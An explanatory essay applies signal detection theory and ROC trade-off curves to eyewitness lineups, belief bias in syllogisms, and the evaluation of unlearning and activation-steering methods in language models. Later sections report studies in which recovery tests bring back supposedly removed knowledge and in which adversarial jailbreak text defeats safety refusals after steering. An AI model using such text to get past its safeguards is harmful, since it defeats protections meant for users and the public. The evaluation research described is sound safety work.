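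We can't tell from the averages in the 2011 review whether sequential lineups do more than make witnesses cautious. With the rates in the table, *d′* is 0.63 for simultaneous lineups and 0.89 for sequential ones, so the sequential procedure still looks better. But Rotello and colleagues quote ratios of hits to false alarms of 5.78 and 7.72 from the same review. With the same hit rates, those ratios imply false-alarm rates of about 0.09 and 0.057, which make *d′* nearly equal, at 1.39 and 1.43. The usual formula for *d′* also fits lineups poorly, because a witness chooses among several faces instead of judging one. In 2012, Palmer and Brewer fitted a more elaborate detection model to published results and found about the same sensitivity for both procedures, but they had to assume that the distributions were equally wide.

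### The ROC experiments

Mickes and colleagues measured the curves instead. Participants watched a video of a man stealing a laptop from an empty office, solved ten anagrams, and then saw either a simultaneous or a sequential lineup. Half of the lineups included the thief. Participants who identified someone rated their confidence from 10 to 100, and each confidence level gave one point on the curve.

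These curves end early. In a fair lineup of six, a witness with no memory of the thief who always picks someone will pick the innocent suspect only one time in six, so the false-alarm rate can't go much above 0.17. Mickes and colleagues therefore compared partial areas:

- With 598 students, the area was 0.13 for simultaneous lineups and 0.09 for sequential ones, a significant difference (2.02 standard errors).
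- With 631 people online, the areas were 0.22 and 0.20, and the difference was not significant (0.70 standard errors).
- With 556 people online and a deliberately unfair lineup, simultaneous lineups had a slight advantage that was not significant. The innocent suspect in this experiment was an altered photograph of the thief himself.

The published areas can't be plain areas under the curve. In the second experiment, false-alarm rates only went up to about 0.10, so no plain area could exceed 0.10. The ranking of the two procedures and the significance tests are therefore easier to interpret than the sizes of the areas.

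The experiments are better evidence against a sequential advantage than for a simultaneous one, since only one of the three differences was significant. All three experiments used the same video and thief, so they can't show how much the result would vary with other faces.

The second experiment also shows how the ratio can favor the worse procedure:

| Procedure | Lowest confidence that counts | H | FA | H/FA |
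|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 10% | 0.530 | 0.098 | 5.4 |
| Sequential | 60% | 0.359 | 0.056 | 6.4 |
| Simultaneous | 70% | 0.432 | 0.057 | 7.6 |

The third row shows that police could get nearly the same false-alarm rate as with sequential lineups, and more hits, by keeping the simultaneous lineup and disregarding hesitant witnesses. A researcher with only the first two rows would miss this and conclude from the ratio that sequential lineups were better.

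By 2014, several ROC studies with 5,411 participants in total had compared the two procedures, and none found sequential lineups more accurate. Rotello and colleagues conclude that a third of police precincts were using the less accurate method.

The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) was more cautious. Its committee agreed that a single ratio mixes discriminability with response bias (sensitivity with criterion, in the terms used here) and called ROC analysis "a positive and promising step". But it described the reported gains for simultaneous lineups as small, and noted that if neither procedure improves discriminability, one that makes witnesses more cautious may still be worth using. Evidence from real police work was mixed. One field study found a modest advantage for sequential lineups when it counted filler picks as false alarms, while a reanalysis of some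 of the cases, using indirect evidence of guilt, favored simultaneous lineups.

### Costs and base rates

Even with a better ROC curve, the police still have to decide how confident a witness needs to be. That decision depends on how often suspects are guilty and how bad each error is, and neither is easy to establish. Mickes and colleagues cite experienced police officers who thought no more than 10% of lineups contain an innocent suspect, and psychologists whose estimates went as high as 50%.

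Suppose identifying an innocent suspect is ten times as bad as missing a guilty one. Then *m*, the number of hits worth giving up to avoid a false alarm, is about 1.1 if 10% of suspects are innocent and 10 if half are. When *m* is 1.1, the best choice in the table above is the simultaneous lineup with every identification counted. When *m* is 10, H − *m* × FA is negative in all three rows, so the police would do better to ignore these identifications or require still more confidence. The disagreement about base rates therefore matters more here than the choice between lineups.

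Some critics of ROC analysis have cited base rates and the consequences of errors as arguments against it. Rotello and Chen (2016), in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, reply that these factors determine the best criterion but don't affect how well witnesses discriminate. They are right about measurement, but the consequences of errors still matter when choosing between procedures whose curves cross.

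### Three outcomes instead of two

A lineup witness can identify the suspect, pick a filler or reject the whole lineup. The suspect may be guilty or innocent, which makes six combinations, but an ROC curve needs four. Researchers usually reduce the six to four by treating filler picks and rejections as the same response. *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information that is critical for both theoretical understanding and applied purposes* (Wells, Smith and Smalarz, 2015) objects that this discards evidence of innocence.

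Here is an invented example of what can be lost:

| Procedure | Suspect | Suspect identified | Filler picked | Lineup rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guilty | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| A | Innocent | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| B | Guilty | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| B | Innocent | 5% | 45% | 50% |

Both procedures have a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so they share a point on the ROC graph. But under procedure B, a filler pick is 4.5 times as likely when the suspect is innocent as when the suspect is guilty, compared with only 1.75 times under A. A detective who used B would have a much better reason to look for another suspect after a filler pick.

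Rotello and Chen reply that the diagnosticity ratio merges the same two responses, so the objection is no reason to prefer the ratio to a curve. This is a good defense against supporters of the ratio, but both measures still leave out useful information. Reporting all six rates along with the curve would fix this.

Counting filler picks as false alarms is not a good substitute, because the curve then shows how well witnesses tell the guilty suspect from everyone in a lineup without him, including fillers the police already know are innocent. Wells and colleagues compared fair lineups with biased ones, in which some fillers looked little like the perpetrator. Fair lineups had the larger area under the curve when only suspect identifications were counted, but biased lineups had the larger area when filler picks were added to the false alarms. Rotello and Chen attribute the reversal to the fillers,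 because it is easier to tell a guilty suspect from people who look nothing like him.

In *Is ROC analysis a tool that should replace probative analysis*, Levi (2016) instead objects that no witness ever compares the guilty suspect with the innocent one, because they appear in different lineups. But a medical test's hit rate and false-alarm rate also come from different patients. An ROC curve describes how well a procedure sorts cases, which doesn't require anyone to see two cases side by side.

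### Does a partial area measure memory?

Fillers cause another problem when researchers compare a lineup with a showup, in which the witness sees only the suspect. A witness who makes a mistaken identification in a showup always picks the suspect, but in a lineup may pick a filler instead. Wells and colleagues call this filler siphoning, and it can lower the false-alarm rate even if the witness's memory is no better.

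Lampinen argued in 2016 that partial areas under the ROC curve are misleading when used to compare showups with lineups. He simulated witnesses with the same *d′* in showups and six-person lineups, and the curve for showups was still higher.

We can calculate the two curves directly. Let the witness identify the most familiar face if its familiarity exceeds a threshold *k*. For a showup, the usual formulas for H and FA apply. For a fair lineup of *n* people,

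FA = [1 − Φ(*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>]/*n*

H = ∫<sub>*k*</sub><sup>∞</sup> φ(*x* − *d′*) × Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The first formula is the chance that at least one of *n* innocent faces exceeds the threshold, divided equally among them. The second adds up the chances that the guilty suspect has familiarity *x* and that all the fillers have less. With a *d′* of 1.5 and six people in the lineup, the hit rates are:

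| FA | H, showup | H, lineup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The lineup has fewer hits because one of the five fillers may happen to look more familiar than the guilty suspect. The gap grows from tiny to substantial as witnesses become more lenient.

Rotello and Chen ran their own simulations and called the differences in partial area trivial. They point out that Lampinen chose fairly lenient thresholds, whereas confident identifications carry the most weight in court. Their defense holds for false-alarm rates up to about 0.05. Lampinen's objection is sound near the end of the lineup curve, because an 8-point gap in the hit rate there could be mistaken for a difference in memory.

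*ROC Analysis in Theory and Practice*, another reply to Lampinen, defends the partial area as a measure of empirical discriminability, meaning how well a procedure separates guilty suspects from innocent ones in practice. It drops the problematic claim that the partial area measures the underlying discriminability of the memories. Two procedures can draw on equally good memories and still differ in how well they sort suspects, which is what a police force needs to know. Psychologists with a theory of memory need to know about the memories themselves.

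Wixted and Mickes (2015), in *ROC Analysis Measures Objective Discriminability for any Eyewitness Identification Procedure*, maintain that lineups yield better discriminability than showups and that siphoning doesn't explain the difference. The calculation above supports the claim about siphoning. If memory were equally good in both procedures, siphoning would leave the lineup curve slightly below the showup curve, so a higher lineup curve must have another cause.

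Supporters of ROC analysis seem to have won most of the argument about measurement. In 2026, Wixted wrote that research on eyewitness identification relies on ROC analysis, although he is one of the method's main advocates. The case against using the diagnosticity ratio to measure accuracy is strong, but the case for simultaneous lineups is weaker because their measured advantage is small.

### Belief bias

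The second dispute is about syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An example is "All birds lay eggs, all robins lay eggs, and therefore all robins are birds." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. In experiments on belief bias, people judge whether arguments like this are valid, and they accept believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones.

For about 30 years, psychologists also thought that people reasoned more accurately when the conclusion was unbelievable. Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this in 2010. Rotello and colleagues reprint the results of one of their experiments, to which *d′* and *c* are added here:

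| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted (H) | Invalid arguments accepted (FA) | H − FA | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0 |

Researchers traditionally compared H − FA, and the gap between 0.25 and 0.36 is statistically significant. But H − FA is a fair measure of accuracy only if the ROC curve is a straight line with a slope of 1. The main difference on the signal detection measures is that people are much more willing to say "valid" when they believe the conclusion.

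The remaining difference in *d′* could come from distributions of unequal width. If we plot z(H) against z(FA), a line with a slope of 0.82 passes through both points, so one ROC curve could have produced them. Two points aren't enough to test this, so Dube, Rotello and Heit asked for confidence ratings. They found bowed curves that were consistent with a change in criterion and no change in accuracy.

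The same confusion affected research on the brain. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, reexamined imaging studies that compared trials on which logic and belief agree with trials on which they conflict. With the rates in the table, people are right on 77% of trials when logic and belief agree and 53.5% when they conflict. This gap of 23.5 points equals the difference between the average acceptance rates for believable and unbelievable conclusions (73.5% and 50%). The two differences are always equal when there are equal numbers of each kind of argument, because both calculations add and subtract the same four rates. Brain activity that follows this "accuracy" may therefore reflect only a readiness to say "valid", not the quality of reasoning.

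### The reply and later evidence

Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that belief bias is more than a shift in criterion. They analyzed old and new data and concluded that the ROC curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most of these experiments. In their analysis, a threshold model fitted the old data better than Dube, Rotello and Heit's signal detection model, and the new data somewhat better. But Dube, Rotello and Heit had found a bowed curve in one experiment even when they traced it by changing the share of valid arguments. The two sides therefore disagreed about the shape of the curve, which ROC analysis was supposed to settle.

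Forced choice avoids this problem because it needs no criterion. In the first two experiments of *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), belief bias disappeared when people saw two syllogisms together and picked the valid one. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) also attributes belief bias to the criterion.

There seem to be exceptions. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, used ROC analysis and found that believability changed accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. The effect was larger for people with higher cognitive ability and for those with unlimited time.

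A later meta-analysis of 22 studies with 993 participants found no general effect of believability on accuracy, though it too found that the effect varied with people's reasoning ability. The 2010 analysis had pooled answers from different people and different syllogisms, which can change the shape of a curve, so the meta-analysis modeled those differences explicitly. It found no consistent departure from equal widths, which means that researchers can often reanalyze old experiments that lack confidence ratings. Dube, Rotello and Heit were largely right about the average effect, but their claim that belief changes only the criterion was too broad.

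### Why replication didn't expose the mistakes

Both findings had replicated many times. Rotello and colleagues argue that the replications made matters worse, because repeating an experiment with an unsuitable measure repeats the error and makes people more confident in it.

The two people in Wixted's memory test had the same *d′* of 2 but scored 84% and 74% because they used different criteria. A researcher who compares their percentages could wrongly conclude that the first person has a better memory. Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely, although it normally protects against false conclusions. The mistake will happen about 29% of the time if each person judges 50 faces, 80% with 200 faces, and 98% with 400.

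Some replications don't collect the data needed to detect the problem. In 2014, researchers at 31 laboratories used more than 4,000 participants to repeat an experiment on whether describing a criminal makes a witness worse at identifying him later. They confirmed that describing him lowers the hit rate. But the criminal was present in every lineup, so they couldn't measure a false-alarm rate, and describing him may only have made the witnesses more cautious. Rotello and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the experiments chosen for a large replication project in psychology used questionable measures of this kind.

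They also give an example in which the measure affects a judgment about fairness. Reports of suspected child abuse in the United States are less accurate for Black children than for White children if accuracy means percent correct. With *d′*, one kind of data shows greater accuracy for Black children and another shows slightly greater accuracy for White children. The clearer difference is in the criterion, since people are more willing to report suspected abuse of Black children. The distinction matters because a difference in accuracy calls for training people to recognize abuse, while a difference in criterion calls for persuading them to apply the same standard to every child.

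A ratio of suppression to damage has the same fault as the diagnosticity ratio, because a developer can raise it by applying a removal method more weakly. The objection about three outcomes also applies, because a model may respond to a dangerous request with a full answer, a safe partial answer, a refusal or gibberish, and an ROC curve reduces these to two outcomes. Researchers comparing removal methods should therefore report how many responses of each kind occurred at each strength tested, separately for target and ordinary prompts.

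## What does a trade-off curve leave out?

A trade-off curve describes a removal method only on the prompts and measures a researcher chose. A different set of ordinary prompts can move the whole curve, and untested side effects don't appear on it. The usual curve also doesn't show whether suppressed knowledge would come back under a harder test, or whether the model replaced an unwanted answer with a helpful alternative or with gibberish.

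### Near and distant prompts

A removal method tends to damage more ordinary prompts the closer they are to the target. When Shkabrii and colleagues removed invented people's occupations but tried to keep their university majors, RMU cut accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT cut it only to 97%. Exactly 16 people shared each of the 64 combinations of occupation and major, so a model couldn't work out one from the other.

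Guessing among the eight majors would give 12.5% accuracy. RMU removed about 92% of the model's accuracy above that level, and PINT removed about 2%. Trying other layers and settings for RMU did not eliminate this difference. The difference probably arises because RMU pushes the activations for all target text toward one vector, and questions about a person's major contain the same name as questions about that person's occupation.

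Other tests show a similar pattern. *DUSK* (2025) separately tests two kinds of fact that a model should keep, those that appear only in the documents to keep and those that also appear in the documents to forget. Most unlearning methods damaged the shared facts more, and performance on both kinds fell more than general ability did. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) also found that performance fell more on retained examples closer to the target, so their method gives those examples extra protection during training.

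*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of neighbor, each close to the target in a different way. If a model has to forget that Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence, other facts about Florence are direct neighbors. Indirect neighbors are related in meaning or context but have no direct link to the target, like the other authors in TOFU. Syntactic neighbors are questions with a similar sentence structure, and earlier work cited in the paper found that performance drops most on these.

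Even a small change can bring a test on distant topics closer to the unlearned material. *BLUR* (2025) replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a keyword from that material. RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, while accuracy for four other methods changed by less than 2 points. RMU went from the most accurate of these five methods to the least accurate.

In terms of signal detection theory, choosing ordinary prompts closer to the target moves the noise distribution toward the signal distribution, so *d′* falls although the method is the same. Here are two invented methods that both suppress 80% of the target behavior:

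| Method | FA, near prompts | FA, distant prompts | *d′*, near | *d′*, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.37 | 3.17 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.12 | 2.72 |

Method A looks more sensitive on distant prompts, and method B on near ones. If researchers pooled the two sets, their ranking of the methods would depend on how many prompts of each kind they included. They should therefore draw one curve for near prompts and another for distant ones, using the same target prompts and strengths for both.

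### Damage that nobody listed

Near and distant test sets can still miss the questions on which a model fails. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for harmless questions that the original model could answer and the unlearned model could not. They wrote the near questions around keywords from the text to be forgotten. For the distant questions, they trained another model to write ones that the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge model gave the unlearned model's answers the lowest possible score on 75.2% of the near questions and 98.7% of the distant ones.

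Ko and colleagues kept only the distant questions that the unlearned model had already failed, so the 98.7% is not a false-alarm rate. It shows that such failures exist, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. The 75.2% is closer to a false-alarm rate, because the choice of near questions didn't depend on the unlearned model's answers. Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by adding the failed questions to the material that the model should keep and repeating the unlearning, but new gaps appeared.

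Researchers can also search for damage without guessing in advance what it might be. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to a model before and after a change. For each group of related prompts, a language model read about 20 pairs of responses and proposed a description of how the two versions differ. A second language model used that description to score new responses without being told which version wrote them. Pope and colleagues kept a description only if the scores separated the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

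They tried this on three changes: training a model on the output of a reasoning model, editing ten facts, and unlearning Harry Potter. The Persona prompts concern personality and values, the BOLD prompts are openings of texts to complete, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences over three runs:

| Change | Persona (135 tested) | BOLD (50 tested) | TruthfulQA (15 tested) |
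|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten factual edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A researcher who used only the Persona prompts would have found no side effects of the unlearning. But on BOLD, the unlearned model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong roles or wrote vague text. The damage was mild, with an average AUC of 0.59 for telling the two versions apart.

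After the ten edits, the model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union in answers to unrelated prompts, apparently because one of the edited facts involved Tirana. A standard version of the Persona test, which measures only whether the model would say "Yes" or "No", showed almost no change.

The method is most useful for choosing what to measure next. A confirmed difference is not necessarily damage, since the model trained on reasoning also became more consistent in rejecting harm. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the prompts and that the search can miss rare failures. A researcher who finds a suspicious difference should write new prompts to test it and measure the false-alarm rate at each strength.

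Side effects seem to be common with steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) defined 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, empathy and refusal, and steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters toward or away from about 50 of them. They steered each behavior at five strengths and had a judge model score every answer on all 67, mostly from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to each behavior's score against steering strength.

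Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviors showed a reliable side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. These average changes, like a fall in MMLU, can't be used as false-alarm rates. The scores also come from a judge model that agreed well with a second judge model but less consistently with a human rater.

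The side effects between two behaviors were often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so a developer can't rule out damage to a behavior just because its vector differs from the one used for steering. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method, which needs no steered answers, correctly predicted the direction of the largest expected effects in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts can help a researcher decide which extra curves to draw, but they aren't accurate enough to replace those curves.

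### Why one axis needs weights

Putting several kinds of damage on one axis means deciding how much each kind matters. The expected cost of a removal method was proportional to 1 − H + *m* × FA with one kind of ordinary prompt. With several kinds, it becomes

1 − H + *m*<sub>1</sub> × FA<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> × FA<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *m*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of prompts that are of kind *j* times the harm of breaking a response to one, divided by the product of the share of target prompts and the harm of a miss.

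Methods A and B have equal hit rates, but which one does less harm depends on how common near prompts are and how bad it is to break the responses to them. If every broken response is equally bad, A does less harm when near prompts make up under 9% of ordinary use, and B does less harm above that. If breaking a response to a near prompt is ten times as bad as breaking another response, perhaps because the people asking are medical researchers who depend on the answers, the threshold falls to 1%.

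A researcher who doesn't know how to weight the different kinds of damage can plot each kind on its own axis and let readers apply their own weights. With two kinds of damage, each configuration becomes a point in three dimensions, and the best configurations form a frontier surface instead of a line. But changing only the removal strength traces a single line through this space, so filling in the surface requires many more runs that also vary a second setting, such as the weight of the retain loss.

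Extra measures also make dominance rare. If rankings on *k* measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two methods beats the other on all of them would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 50% for two measures, 25% for three and about 0.05% for twelve. Real measures are correlated, which makes dominance more common than this, but with enough measures almost no method will dominate another.

A small set of curves is easier to read. Each panel plots suppression against one kind of damage, with the same strengths marked in all panels. Without the marks, a reader might combine good results from different panels even though no single strength achieves both.

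Ong and colleagues' results suggest that a few panels could cover much of the damage from steering. A shift between elaborate and terse answers explained about 64% of the variation in side effects, which effectively had about five independent dimensions. However, roughly half of the reliable effects hardly changed when the researchers removed this main pattern. Safety-related behaviors also followed different patterns in different model families, so they should have their own panels.

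### Removal that lasts

A model can stop giving an answer while the information behind it remains in the network. Shkabrii and colleagues tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the next token from a model's activations. They trained the probe on ordinary text and applied it to text that the model was meant to forget. At the layer where it worked best, the probe recovered fewer of the forgotten tokens from models treated with PINT than from models treated with any other method.

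Qian and colleagues applied three recovery tests to the six methods from their radar charts, on three models, and counted how many suppressed answers returned. No method did well on all three of forgetting, resistance to recovery and reasoning. Answers to indirect questions were often easier to recover than answers to direct ones.

These recovery rates can change the first axis of a trade-off curve. If *R* is the share of suppressed responses that return, then

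lasting hit rate = H × (1 − *R*)

Here are the results for three methods on Llama-3.1-8B with direct questions. Task vectors, the last method, work by subtracting from the model's weights the change that fine-tuning on the unwanted text would produce. The recovery figure is from the most successful of the three tests:

| Method | Removed at first | Recovered | Still removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 85.7% | 10% |
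| NPO | 71.9% | 82.3% | 13% |
| Task vectors | 59.0% | 39.0% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming that both rates cover the same questions. Gradient ascent and NPO removed more at first, but task vectors left far more of the knowledge suppressed after the recovery test. A researcher would have to repeat the test at every strength, because *R* may change with strength. The result is still an upper limit, since a better recovery test might bring back more.

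Lasting removal matters most for hazardous knowledge and for models whose weights anyone can download, and less for habits such as sycophancy.

Harder tests can also change results on the other axis. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to refuse fewer safe requests that sound dangerous, while still refusing harmful ones. They compared five steering methods, using training examples or constraints meant to preserve the refusals of harmful requests.

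Goyal and Daumé found significant losses on general knowledge and mathematics in only one of the 20 combinations of method and model. Safety on plainly worded harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 percentage points. When they added adversarial text designed to get around safety training, safety fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points.

For example, steering Llama-3.1-8B with the difference between average activations raised its compliance with safe requests from 84% to 92%. Its rate of safe responses fell only from 97% to 93% on plain harmful requests, but from 55% to 27% on harmful requests with the adversarial text. A curve based on plain requests would have missed most of this loss. The activations for harmful requests with the adversarial text were close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests probably makes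 it more willing to answer these too.

In that experiment, refusing harmful requests was a behavior to keep, so the adversarial test belongs on the collateral-loss axis. If a developer wanted to stop a model from assisting with violence, the same test would belong on the suppression axis. Goyal and Daumé plot safety with and without the adversarial text and join each pair of points with an arrow. Trade-off curves could show the same comparison, with one curve for plain prompts and one for adversarial prompts at the same strengths.

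### Responses of more than two kinds

Scoring every response as either suppressed or unsuppressed hides partial answers, clarifying questions and safe alternatives. In their study of system prompts, for example, Gupta and Tanwisuth distinguished six types of response, then merged them into two categories, refusals and everything else.

If the kinds of response have a natural order, a researcher can use them like a radiologist's confidence ratings. Here are invented results for one method at one strength:

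| Response | Dangerous requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | 4 |
| Safe alternative | 25 | 6 |
| Partial answer | 5 | 10 |
| Full answer | 10 | 80 |

Counting only refusals as suppression gives a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04. Adding safe alternatives raises these to 0.85 and 0.10, and adding partial answers raises them to 0.90 and 0.20. *d′* stays between 2.0 and 2.3, so here the choice of scoring rule has much the same effect as a change in criterion. Two teams using different rules could report hit rates 30 points apart for the same responses. Computing the AUC from all four kinds of response avoids the need to choose a rule, and gives 0.90 at this strength.

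Other responses don't fit into such an order. A clarifying question may be the best reply to an ambiguous request but a nuisance after a clear one, and gibberish isn't a stronger form of refusal. A model may also make things up after unlearning. In TOFU, one fictional author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. After moderately strong unlearning with PINT, the model gave their occupations as actor and professor of literature. A model never trained on facts about the author also made up occupations, so this counts as successful forgetting. But "I don't know" would serve a user who wants the truth better.

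To handle unordered responses, a researcher using detection theory has to place each prompt on two or more scales of evidence. One scale might represent how dangerous a request seems to the model, and another how ambiguous it seems. The model refuses in one region of this space, asks a question in another, and answers in a third. The researcher has to estimate where each kind of prompt lies, how much it varies on each scale, how the scales are correlated, and where the boundaries between responses are.

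Testing a single strength doesn't provide enough data for this. With four kinds of response and two kinds of prompt, there are only six independent rates. Even a simple version of the theory, with two scales, normal distributions and two straight boundaries, has eight unknowns. Testing a second strength adds six rates. If the higher strength only shifts the boundaries, without tilting them or moving the distributions, it adds two unknowns, and the researcher can fit the theory and check it. But this assumes that strength changes only the criterion, not sensitivity, which was only approximately true in the language-model experiments that tested a similar separation.

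A developer who only has to choose a setting can avoid these assumptions by assigning a penalty to each kind of response on each kind of prompt, multiplying it by how often that combination occurs, and adding up the results. The developer can use the totals to rank the tested settings, but not to predict how a method would perform at other strengths.
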